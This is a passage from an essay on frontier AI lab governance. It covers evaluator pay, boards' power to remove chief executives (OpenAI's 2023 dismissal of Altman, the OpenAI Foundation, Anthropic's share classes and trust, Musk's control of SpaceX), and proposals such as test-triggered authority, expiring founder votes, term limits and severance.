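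When a lab's shares are rising quickly, good researchers will want a great deal of cash to work as evaluators without shares, or they will take another job. If 100 evaluators each wanted an extra $2 million a year, the lab would pay an extra $200 million a year, which is a lot for a start-up but only 0.02% of the value of a $1 trillion company. Evaluators who had worked elsewhere in the lab would also need to sell the shares they already had, or exchange them for a diversified fund, before starting the job, because a new salary alone would leave most of their conflict of interest in place.

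An evaluator who gains nothing from a successful release, but expects blame for a harmful one, may also be too cautious and object to models that are safe enough. The lab can reduce this risk by asking evaluators to estimate the danger and having someone else weigh it against the benefits. It should not pay evaluators for each danger they find.

One reader of the essay argued further for the change on the grounds that it is easy to make, so outsiders can learn something about a lab from its decision. A company might have honest reasons to refuse, such as difficulty in hiring. But a leader who says safety comes first should at least be able to explain why the people checking safety need to own shares.

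Evaluators paid only in cash would still depend on the chief executive if he could dismiss them, cut their salaries or leave them out of important meetings. Their colleagues would still own shares and might resent a warning that cost them money. An evaluator who needs the salary to pay a mortgage, and whose manager wants the model released, may find it just as hard to object as one with stock options.

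## Who can overrule or remove the leader

A chief executive who can dismiss a lab's safety staff may answer to people who can dismiss her. In the earlier model, the threat of removal affects a leader more if she values control more. A leader who values control at $2 billion obeys a rule to pause only if her chance of being caught and removed exceeds 35%, while a 12.5% chance is enough for one who values it at $20 billion.

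Those percentages assume that a leader who loses the vote also loses the job. Suppose the board has a 50% chance of discovering a violation and then an 80% chance of voting to remove the leader. If she can force her way back three times out of four, her chance of losing the job is only 10%. The leader who values control at $20 billion will then ignore the rule, even though the board has a clear right to remove her and would probably use it if it discovered the violation.

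### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. A nonprofit controlled the company, so the board had the legal right to fire him. Altman had no shares to vote, and investors could not replace the directors. Four of the six directors supported the decision, and the other two were Altman and Brockman.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors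 who had removed him left the board.

The directors kept their legal powers throughout. They gave way because almost all the company's staff could have left to build the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would have overseen them.

It is hard to say why so many employees signed. Some were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board had explained so little. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

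The episode also does not show what would happen if a board removed a leader for breaking a safety rule. An independent review concluded that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Employees might have reacted differently to proof that he had released a dangerous model against the board's orders. But directors and leaders at every lab now know that a leader can be voted out and regain the job within a week.

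### OpenAI since the restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company when it restructured in October 2025. The foundation owns 26% of the commercial company and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove all of its directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

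This veto gives the overseers a less drastic option than dismissal. In the model's main example, overseers who can only dismiss the leader must be more than 25% likely to do so after discovering a breach. If they can also stop the release, and discover any breach they notice early enough to do so, she gains her $2.5 billion only when they miss the breach, so a 12.5% chance of dismissal is enough. A veto alone would not deter her, because she would lose nothing by trying.

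The veto matters only if the committee steps in. An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If nobody tells the committee about a worrying test result, that decision will probably stand.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. A director who approved a risky release on the commercial board may have to decide, as a foundation director, whether the people who approved it should keep their seats. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thought directors with both roles would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

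Two members of the foundation's board do not sit on the commercial board. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. They can watch for problems, but they would probably need the support of colleagues who sit on both boards to remove a director.

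The agreement may also change. A critic told Fortune in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic divides power among five classes of share, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
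|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | Seven co-founders, through a company they own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

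According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote described in the final prospectus elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The trust elects three others on its own and a fourth subject to an additional approval.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how the founders' share is voted, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, so no one founder controls it. The five founders who are not Amodeis could in principle vote Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, off the board. Lichtenberg reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would too, so the other shareholders would in effect decide.

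The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have stayed at the company for 90 days. If exactly three stayed, two of them could still control 50.1% of the general vote. After the share disappears, the board will split into three groups that face election in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). That would slow a hostile takeover, but it would also slow shareholders' efforts to replace directors who had failed to control a chief executive.

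Since a board normally hires and dismisses the chief executive, the trust's four directors could remove Amodei if they all agreed. An empty seat would make this much harder. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the charter let the chief executive break ties. If the remaining directors had split three to three over whether to remove Amodei, he might therefore have had the casting vote, unless he had to stand aside.

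It is less clear who can overrule Amodei on a single release. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it acts mainly through the directors it picks. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule requiring such a decision to go to the board. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point because its safety committee has a written power to stop a release.

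Anthropic's overseers are more separate from the people they oversee. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier said could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' influence should fade as trustees who never needed their approval choose new ones.

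The founders still have some access to the process of choosing trustees. Trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, and a company may reasonably want to check a candidate for conflicts of interest. But the model predicts that leaders who want influence will seek a say over those who oversee them, so a candidate's withdrawal after such a notice would deserve some attention.

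### Who can overrule the trust

The trust can itself be overruled, but who can do it seems to have changed with the listing. In June, Fortune described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could use. In October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained such a power. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

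If he is right, employees could settle a fight between the trust and the founders by voting, as well as by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did. This could protect a popular founder from a trust trying to enforce a safety rule. But it would also stop the founders from taking away the trust's powers unless their employees agreed, and employees who joined because they worry about AI might refuse.

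A company needs some way to override its trustees, because four people whom nobody else could remove might become careless or misunderstand the technology. For the public, the safest people to hold that power would be those who gain nothing from a faster release, which excludes founders and employees with shares.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company xAI, has no comparable check. Musk held more than 82% of the votes when the company listed in 2026, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. The other shareholders cannot fire him, although he said at Tesla that he wanted shareholders there to be able to do so if he went insane.

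Musk's pay at SpaceX depends on goals the company may take many years to reach. Like shares, such pay can make a leader more careful about accidents that would ruin the company, though distant goals can also give the leader a reason to hurry. It normally also disciplines executives because the board can dismiss them before they are paid, but that threat is weak when the executive controls who sits on the board.

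In the model's terms, Musk's chance of losing his job for breaking a safety rule is close to zero. His decision would depend on fines, his rank among rivals and his concern for the public. He has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and he has the votes to order a long pause without asking anyone. But nobody inside the company could make him pause, so the checks would have to come from regulators, courts, lenders and customers.

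### Power without votes

OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but their pressure got it reversed. They had informal control, which is power over decisions that comes from being hard to replace or from supplying money, computing power or staff loyalty rather than from legal rights. Weiss argues that informal control is one of the main weaknesses of labs that give formal power to outsiders with no financial stake. Even overseers who want exactly what the public wants may give in to a funder if the lab would otherwise fail.

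For example, suppose a trust controls a lab that depends on one cloud company for cash and computing power. The trust wants six months of safety tests before a release. The cloud company wants the release now and threatens to withdraw. If it does, the lab will close and a less careful rival will take its place. The table shows each outcome's score for the public and for the cloud company.

| Outcome | Value to the public | Value to the cloud company |
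|---|---|---|
| Release after the tests | 100 | 10 |
| Release now | 60 | 15 |
| The cloud company withdraws and the lab closes | 20 | 0 |

The trustees care only about the public and hold every vote, but if they believe the threat, they will choose 60 over 20 and release the model now. Replacing them would not help, because even more principled trustees would face the same choice.

The threat should not be very believable, though, since the cloud company would give up 10 by carrying it out. If q is the chance that it withdraws anyway, insisting on the tests is worth

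100(1 − q) + 20q = 100 − 80q

to the public. This is more than 60 as long as q is below 50%, so the trust should insist. The calculation changes if the cloud company could hire the lab's researchers and build the model itself. If that were worth 12 to it, withdrawing would pay better than waiting for the tests. Microsoft's job offer in 2023 had much the same effect, because it gave both the investor and the staff somewhere else to go.

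A founder can use the same kind of threat. Suppose the trust catches a founder skipping the tests and considers dismissing him. The public gets 60 if he stays, 100 if he is dismissed and the lab carries on under someone more careful, and 20 if he is dismissed and most of the researchers follow him to a new lab with no trust. The trust should again give way if it thinks dismissing him is more than 50% likely to lead to the last outcome.

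Founders can often make this threat more believable than a funder can. A funder who withdraws may lose its whole investment, while a famous founder can raise money for a new lab and keep much of his influence. He need not make the threat aloud, because the trustees can work out who would follow him. Shleifer and Vishny described this kind of personal loyalty, which grows as the founder hires more people who come to work with him.

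A founder who threatens to leave may sincerely think the overseers are wrong, and his colleagues may follow because they agree. Either way, if the overseers give in whenever a threat is believable, the founder will learn that he can ignore them, and their legal powers will gradually become worthless. It may be worth accepting a bad outcome once to avoid this, though trustees who care about the public will find that very hard when the outcome might be a more dangerous lab.

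Anthropic's suppliers can have power over the company without general voting rights. According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, in shares with no general vote. But suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which chip deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Google has also agreed to provide another $10 billion under certain conditions. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

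The listing has probably weakened such threats for now. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale, and has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from 30 September. The trust's directors could therefore approve a pause without the company immediately needing anyone's permission to pay its bills. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, so it will need its customers, investors and suppliers to stay with it.

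### The case for founder control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, makes a serious argument for protecting founders from removal. An entrepreneur may believe in a strategy that investors cannot yet judge, and if they can dismiss her, they may do so just before it pays off. She therefore keeps control so that she can carry out the strategy as she sees fit. If it succeeds, the profits go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

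The argument can apply to safety when a founder's vision includes caution. Suppose a lab's founders want to hold back a model for a year, but most shareholders want to sell it immediately. Founders with 50.1% of the general vote can reject a shareholder proposal to speed up and keep their own three directors in place. A lab with ordinary shares might have to give way or face a takeover. Anthropic presumably has this kind of conflict in mind when its filing describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

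But the same votes would protect founders who wanted to release a model too early. Protection from shareholders makes a lab safer only if its founders are more careful than its shareholders, and stay that way for as long as they have the votes. In the workplace injury studies, powerful executives similarly seemed to act on whatever they already cared about.

Ritter found that dual-class technology companies outperformed similar stocks, but he measured returns to shareholders, so his finding does not help to settle this. The risky release in the earlier example enriched shareholders at society's expense, and a founder who chose it would have improved the company's record in his data. Investors have increasingly accepted dual-class structures. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over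 the previous four and a half decades.

The best public safety argument for founder control is that founders usually know more about the technology than outside overseers do. Weiss distinguishes conflict problems, where managers put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, where they fail to recognise a danger. Outside overseers may have fewer conflicts than founders, but knowing less can make it harder for them to recognise a danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October, its trustees included a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

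Suppose a lab develops 100 models, of which five are dangerous. The founder can always tell which ones, but he releases half of them anyway because he cares about rank. The overseers don't care about rank, but they catch only 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly block 20% of the safe ones. On average the founder releases 2.5 dangerous models and the overseers 1.5, but the overseers also block 19 safe ones. If blocking a safe model costs society $1 billion, the overseers do better only if a dangerous release causes more than $19 billion of harm.

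For the accidents that people worry about most, the harm could be far greater than that, so even overseers who know little might be worth having. For small risks, the founder would do better. A lab can also improve this trade-off by giving the overseers their own technical staff. If the overseers then wrongly blocked only 5% of safe models, the threshold would fall to about $4.8 billion.

### What makes a removal right credible

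Overseers can hardly use their power to remove a leader if they depend on that leader to tell them about problems. They need reports from safety staff and outside testers that do not pass through the chief executive. They also need evidence they can show to others. OpenAI's directors told employees that Altman had not been candid but gave them little evidence to judge that claim, and employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors most of them did not know.

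Dismissing a leader is less frightening for those who stay if a successor is ready. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days, and the first of them wanted Altman back. In the example of the founder who skipped the tests, suppose that without an obvious replacement there is a 60% chance that the researchers will leave with him. Dismissing him is then worth 52 to the public, less than the 60 from letting him stay. If a respected deputy who already runs much of the research cuts that chance to 30%, dismissal is worth 76. A leader who keeps driving out strong deputies, as insecure leaders tended to do in Maner and Mead's experiments, therefore weakens the board as well as the lab.

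Staff and funders must also be willing to stay. A board can ask investors and suppliers to commit money and computing power that they cannot withdraw because the chief executive has changed, and it can keep enough cash to survive a few bad months. Staff loyalty is harder to secure by contract. It would help if employees knew which safety breaches would lead to the chief executive's dismissal, and agreed with the rule before it applied to someone they admired. If an investor refused to promise its support after a dismissal for an agreed breach, the board would learn that its legal right to remove the chief executive might be hard to use in practice.

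The people who vote on removing the leader should include enough members whom he did not choose. Suppose the founders' three directors at Anthropic would always support the chief executive, and each of the trust's four directors would vote to dismiss him for a serious breach with 80% probability. A majority would then need all four trust directors, and if they decide independently, they would all vote to dismiss him only 41% of the time. If all seven directors were as independent as those four, a majority would vote to dismiss him about 97% of the time.

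## Making authority conditional, temporary or exchangeable

Dismissal takes away all of a leader's influence at once, so she will fight hard against it and a board will hesitate to use it. A lab could instead agree in advance that part of her authority will pass to someone else after a failed test, expire on a fixed date, or end in return for something she values.

### Control that depends on results

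Investors who fund start-ups have a similar problem, because founders often enjoy running their companies as well as profiting from them. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) models a contract between a wealthy investor, who wants only money, and an entrepreneur with no money, who also values other rewards from the project. The contract cannot list every future decision, so it has to settle who will make them.

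Suppose a project is equally likely to go well or badly, and someone must then decide whether to continue it or sell it. The investor receives all the money, and the entrepreneur gets pleasure from continuing that he values at $30 million. These invented figures are in millions of dollars:

| How the project goes | Investor's money from continuing | Entrepreneur's pleasure from continuing | Investor's money from selling | Better choice for the two together |
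|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 70 | 30 | 80 | Continue |
| Badly | 40 | 30 | 80 | Sell |

An investor who always had control would sell even when the project was going well. The entrepreneur would gladly make up the $10 million difference, but he has no money. If he always had control, he would refuse to sell a failing project unless the investor paid him at least $30 million. The investor would then receive at most $60 million on average and would not fund a $70 million project. But if the entrepreneur has control when the project goes well and the investor has control when it goes badly, each makes the better choice, and the investor receives $75 million on average.

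Ordinary debt works in much this way, since a borrower stays in charge while he makes his payments and lenders can take over if he stops. One of the main results in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* is about the advantages of such debt. A later comment with the same title showed that the result on contingent control holds only under an additional condition, so such control is not the best answer to every conflict of this kind.

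In the example, the two people who sign the contract bear all of its consequences, whereas a dangerous release by a lab also harms the public. Left to themselves, a lab's leader and investors would probably agree to hand over control later than the public would want.

Venture capitalists write such contracts. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. Later events could switch voting control in 18% of the financing rounds, and in 25% of companies' first rounds. In one contract, the investors would gain voting control if earnings fell below an agreed level. In another, they would gain a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months.

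Control can also move towards the founder. In 95% of the rounds, the investors agreed to give up most of their special powers if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at a share price three times what they had paid. Kaplan and Stromberg point out that this gives the entrepreneur a reason besides money to perform. It also suggests that a board can reward a leader who wants authority by granting it gradually as the leader earns it, which would answer An's argument that a board has little to offer such a leader.

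### A safety test as the trigger

An AI lab could write a similar rule for releases. The chief executive would decide whether to release each model that passed an agreed set of safety tests. If a model failed, a committee whose members she had not chosen would decide instead, until the model passed. If three models failed within two years, the committee would decide on every release for the following year.

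OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, but only if it chooses to step in. Under this rule, the decision would pass to the committee automatically, and the chief executive would have to persuade it. That would make it easier to stand up to a popular leader. The directors who dismissed Altman had to decide when to act and then defend their timing, whereas a committee could point to a test result and a rule that everyone had accepted a year earlier.

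The rule gives the chief executive a reason to make models safer, but also a reason to make the test easier. Suppose she values the decision on one model at $3 billion, and the model has a 60% chance of failing. If better safety work cut that chance to 20%, she would gain

0.4 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion.

She would gain exactly as much from a friendlier tester who cut it to 20%. She would choose whichever of the two is easier, so the choice of tester matters at least as much as the choice of test.

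Venture capitalists seem wary of tying control of a board to measured performance. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, 19.2% of financing rounds had terms that would shift board rights if the company missed a dividend or failed to buy back the investors' shares when required. Only 0.5% tied board rights to financial performance, and none tied them to non-financial performance, such as whether a product worked. Investors did use non-financial measures when less was at stake, for example by releasing more money once the company completed new clinical tests.

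Contracts in volatile, research-heavy industries also relied less on explicit targets. More of the founder's shares depended on staying with the company, and therefore on the board's judgement of the founder. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that targets in such industries are noisier measures of performance and easier to game. Both problems are probably worse for targets based on AI safety than for those based on a start-up's sales.

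A missed payment makes a good trigger because nobody has to interpret it. A lab could set a similarly clear trigger by giving the decision to the committee unless an outside evaluator has signed a pass by a fixed date. The evaluator would first need an agreed number of weeks with the model, so a chief executive who delayed access would lose authority instead of gaining time.

She could still try to game the test. Suppose a dangerous model fails 80% of the time. If the lab can run the test five times and submit the best result, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once, assuming the results are independent. The lab could also train the model on problems that resemble the test, or submit a more cautious version than the one it plans to sell. To prevent this, the evaluator should keep some of the problems secret, count every attempt and test the version that customers will use. Someone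 other than the chief executive should choose the evaluator and set its fee.

Even an honestly run test sometimes gives the wrong result. Yerramilli (2011) modelled contracts under which a manager keeps control only if the company does well on a measure that does not always reflect its true condition. Suppose 10 of a lab's next 100 models are dangerous, and the test correctly fails 8 of them but also fails 9 of the 90 safe ones. The committee would decide on 17 models, more than half of them safe. If a failed test banned a model automatically, the lab would lose nine safe models. A committee that could examine the evidence might release most of those nine within weeks, so when a test is noisy, it is better for a failure to transfer the decision to the committee than to ban the model.

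The rule will come under most pressure just after a valuable model fails, when the chief executive asks the board for an exception. Directors who own shares may want to agree. The lab could require that people with no financial stake in the release, such as Anthropic's trustees, approve any exception.

### Founder votes that expire

A fixed expiry date on a leader's authority is harder to game than a safety test. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that founders' extra votes should expire after a set number of years unless the other shareholders vote to renew them. If those shareholders refused, every share would carry one vote.

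A founder's vision is arguably worth most when a company first lists its shares, and less once the founder has carried it out. Over time, founders also tend to sell shares but keep their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their bad decisions.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this prediction by matching dual-class American companies with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2019. They compared the companies' Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. The dual-class companies' Q was 14% higher on average at the end of the year of listing. That premium then shrank, and about seven to nine years after listing it became a discount.

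Two other findings fit the argument. Among companies that founders still helped run, the early premium came mainly from those with younger founders, who presumably had not yet finished carrying out their vision. In the years after listing, companies lost value more sharply if the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened.

Cremers and colleagues warn, however, that companies choose their own share structures. Investors may accept extra votes for founders when a company is fashionable, and its share price may later fall for reasons unrelated to those votes. An earlier account of the research, *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), offers limited evidence against this explanation. Companies that began with a valuation premium gradually lost it, while those that began with a discount kept it. If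 unusual valuations had simply been returning to normal, the discounts should have shrunk too. The result also means that a seven-year limit would come too late for companies whose investors distrusted the founders from the start.

Founders rarely give up extra votes unprompted. Only about 20% of dual-class companies merged their share classes within a decade of listing. The Council of Institutional Investors therefore asked the Nasdaq exchange to require newly listed companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years, unless the other shareholders agreed to an extension of up to seven more years. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* called a compulsory time limit "extremely unwise".

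Bernard Sharfman, who also opposes compulsory limits, explained in a comment on a CFA Institute page that his argument rests on the skewness of stock market returns. A few companies produce most of the market's gains, so a rule that weakened one of their founders might cost investors more than it saved them elsewhere. A frontier AI lab could well be one of those companies. But a few companies could also cause most of the harm from AI, and the public might reasonably accept lower investor returns in exchange for a check on those companies' founders.

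An expiry date also offers little protection if it is easy to change. In *Extending dual-class stock*, Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2024) examined how companies prolong unequal voting rights beyond the date they first promised. In one case, a Delaware court accepted an extension by the advertising technology company Trade Desk.

Anthropic's founders lose their controlling vote if too few of them stay at the company. A limit of seven years from the company's listing would instead end that vote in November 2033. By then, Anthropic may already have made its most dangerous decisions. The vote would also pass to ordinary shareholders, who might want faster releases than the founders did. Neither Ritter's figures nor the valuation studies can show whether such a limit would make the public safer. If the limit were meant to improve safety, it would make more sense for a body with no financial interest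 in the company to receive the expired votes and decide whether to renew them.

### When a leader cannot be reappointed

A founder whose extra votes are about to expire must win other people's support to stay in charge. A chief executive in a final fixed term has less reason to please anyone, because she must leave however well she behaves. The best evidence on how people act in that position comes from politicians with term limits.

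Mayors in Brazil can serve up to two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. In Itapetinga, the auditors found that the municipality had advertised contracts for school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had bid in time.

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used these audits to compare 270 first-term mayors with 206 second-term mayors. Corruption involved 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences among the mayors and among their municipalities, the paper found that first-term mayors, who could run again, misappropriated 27% less.

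To check whether second-term mayors had just had longer to learn how to steal, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who had as much political experience, and the result held. It also held when they compared places where the previous mayor had barely won re-election with places where he had barely lost.

First- and second-term mayors behaved much the same where there were local media or a public prosecutor, but the gap between them was nine percentage points where there were no local media. The hope of re-election also had less effect on violations that voters were unlikely to notice. A lab leader who wants another term may likewise avoid public scandals but leave a weakness in the lab's safety testing that outsiders can't see.

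Later audits weaken the case against term limits. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used a language model to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. Mayors who could run again still appeared less corrupt, but the difference was smaller than in the original study and statistically significant on only one of three measures. The difference was close to zero between 2005 and 2012 and large between 2013 and 2015.

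Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions partly explain this. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face legal action than those elected in 2000 or 2012, and they faced that threat whether or not they could run again. This suggests that a fixed term for a lab leader is less risky if the leader can still face penalties after leaving.

The American evidence is also mixed. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied state governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that Democratic governors taxed and spent more per person when a term limit barred them from running again. In the working-paper version, they also found effects on minimum wages and on compensation for injured workers. This is weaker evidence of bad behaviour than stolen lunch money, because some voters want higher spending. The effect on taxes and spending had faded when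 they added data up to the mid-1990s.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). Nearly a third of the states had moved from a one-term to a two-term limit. A governor in a second and final term does not face re-election, but has already won it once and gained experience.

A simplified version of their model shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose three-quarters of new governors are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they work hard and succeed 80% of the time if they don't. Incompetent governors never succeed. Voters re-elect only governors who succeed.

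| Governor | Chance of being competent | Works hard? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot run again | 75% | No | 60% |
| First term, can run again | 75% | Yes | 75% |
| Second term, cannot run again | 100% | No | 80% |

The chance to run again adds 15 percentage points in the first term, while having won reelection adds 20 points among governors who cannot run again. In the real data, Alt and colleagues found that the two effects were similar in size. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, both under governors who could run again and under those in a second term.

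A lab that wants time limits should therefore probably choose two shorter terms, with a serious review between them, over a single long one. Overseers could then see how the leader handles a burdensome safety rule before they trust her with a second term, when they would have less to offer her.

Term limits can also make it easier for voters to identify politicians who do not share their preferences, according to Smart and Sturm's *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*. A limit reduces the value of holding office, so politicians have less reason to hide what they want. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off. At a lab, a leader who cared less about reappointment might reveal sooner that she thought the safety rules were a nuisance. But this helps only if the lab can survive what she does before she is replaced.

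A leader who cares about her legacy would be especially hard to restrain near the end of a fixed term. In the main example, she values control at $20 billion, so a 20% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $4 billion. Suppose she has a ten-year term and the value of control declines evenly over it. With one year left, control is worth $2 billion to her, and the same 20% chance of dismissal is an expected loss of only $0.4 billion. If she still cares just as much about whether her lab stays ahead after she leaves, the rank she gains by ignoring the pause is still worth $2 billion to her, which is now more than the expected loss.

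### Paying a leader to leave

A lab could also pay its leader to leave. In *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures* (2003), the economists Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez modelled a chief executive who has some influence over whether the board replaces him. For example, a chief executive might value keeping his job at $50 million, while a better manager would make the company worth $200 million more. If he can block the replacement, both he and the company gain if it pays him $60 million to leave.

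A stronger board could save the $60 million by dismissing him without compensation. But a chief executive who expects this has less reason to work on improvements that pay off only if he stays. Almazan and Suarez showed that shareholders can therefore sometimes do better with a somewhat entrenched chief executive and generous severance than with one they can dismiss cheaply.

The sums are much larger at a frontier lab. Buying out the leader in the main example would cost $20 billion, or 2% of a company worth $1 trillion. Shareholders would pay that if a successor raised the company's value by more than $20 billion, but not if the successor was merely more careful, because most of the benefit would go to the public. A government or a foundation might want to pay, but it would have to justify giving $20 billion to one of the richest people in the world for leaving a job.

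There is also little evidence that controllers sell real authority for money. In Hauser and Lauterbach's study of Israeli controllers, nearly all of those who gave up votes kept their majorities.

Severance can also make a leader less careful. If she receives it even after breaking a rule, the expected cost of a violation falls to

d × r × (B − severance).

Severance of $8 billion reduces her expected loss from a 20% chance of removal from $4 billion to $2.4 billion. That is less than the $2.5 billion she gains by ignoring the pause, so she ignores it. The contract should therefore deny severance to a leader who has broken a safety rule, and let the company reclaim it if the breach is discovered later. Even then, a board that wanted her gone quickly might call her dismissal a resignation and pay her anyway.

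Buyouts also reward leaders for being hard to remove. A leader who expects a buyout can raise the price by gathering loyal staff or making herself essential to a large contract. Fixing the amount when she takes the job would reduce this problem, though she could still refuse to leave for that sum.

Money will have the least effect on leaders such as Altman, who says there is nothing more he wants to buy. A leader who wants influence for public ends may also refuse to leave for any sum if she thinks a less careful person would replace her. She might leave without payment if she trusted her successor, so giving her a say in choosing that person could persuade her more effectively than a large payment, although it would also let her keep some influence.

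### A role worth leaving for

A new role might give a departing leader some of what money cannot. Suppose the leader in the example values the final say over her lab at $5 billion, and her standing and effect on the world at $15 billion. If another role preserved $12 billion of that $15 billion, the payment needed to make her leave would fall from $20 billion to $8 billion. No one knows how real leaders would divide the total, and this part of the argument relies more on reasoning than on evidence.

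The right role would depend on the leader. Hassabis has said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more science with it. Someone with that preference might be glad to run a research institute with guaranteed computing power. Altman has said he already has the most interesting and most impactful job in the world, so almost any other role would look like a demotion to him. Public recognition might make a new role more attractive, but a purely ceremonial post would probably not tempt a leader who wants influence.

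A role inside the lab could leave the former leader informally in charge. Senior researchers who joined because of her might keep taking her advice, and her successor might hesitate to reverse her decisions while she sat on the board. The lab could reduce this risk by giving her a separate budget and no part in releases, appointments or the successor's review. It could also copy a term from one of the contracts in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, under which a founder dismissed for misconduct would keep the money from his shares but lose their voting rights.

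A role outside the lab could help her build a rival, as Microsoft's job offer in 2023 could have helped Altman. Venture capitalists try to prevent this with non-compete clauses, which appeared in about 70% of the financing rounds. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce these clauses, except against some owners who sell their stake in a business. A lab could instead fund the new role year by year, for work such as medical research or safety testing that would not help her train a competing model.

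### Comparing the three

| Approach | Part of the leader's reward it acts on | What it needs to work | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional authority | Discretion over releases | A test the leader cannot influence and a committee that can decide quickly | The leader may work on passing the test instead of making models safe |
| Time limits | How long the leader can expect to keep control | Somebody suitable to receive the authority, and penalties that outlast the term | The threat of dismissal weakens as the end approaches |
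| Paid exit or a new role | What the leader would lose by leaving | Somebody willing to pay, a trusted successor and loss of the offer after a breach | Leaders gain by making themselves hard to remove |

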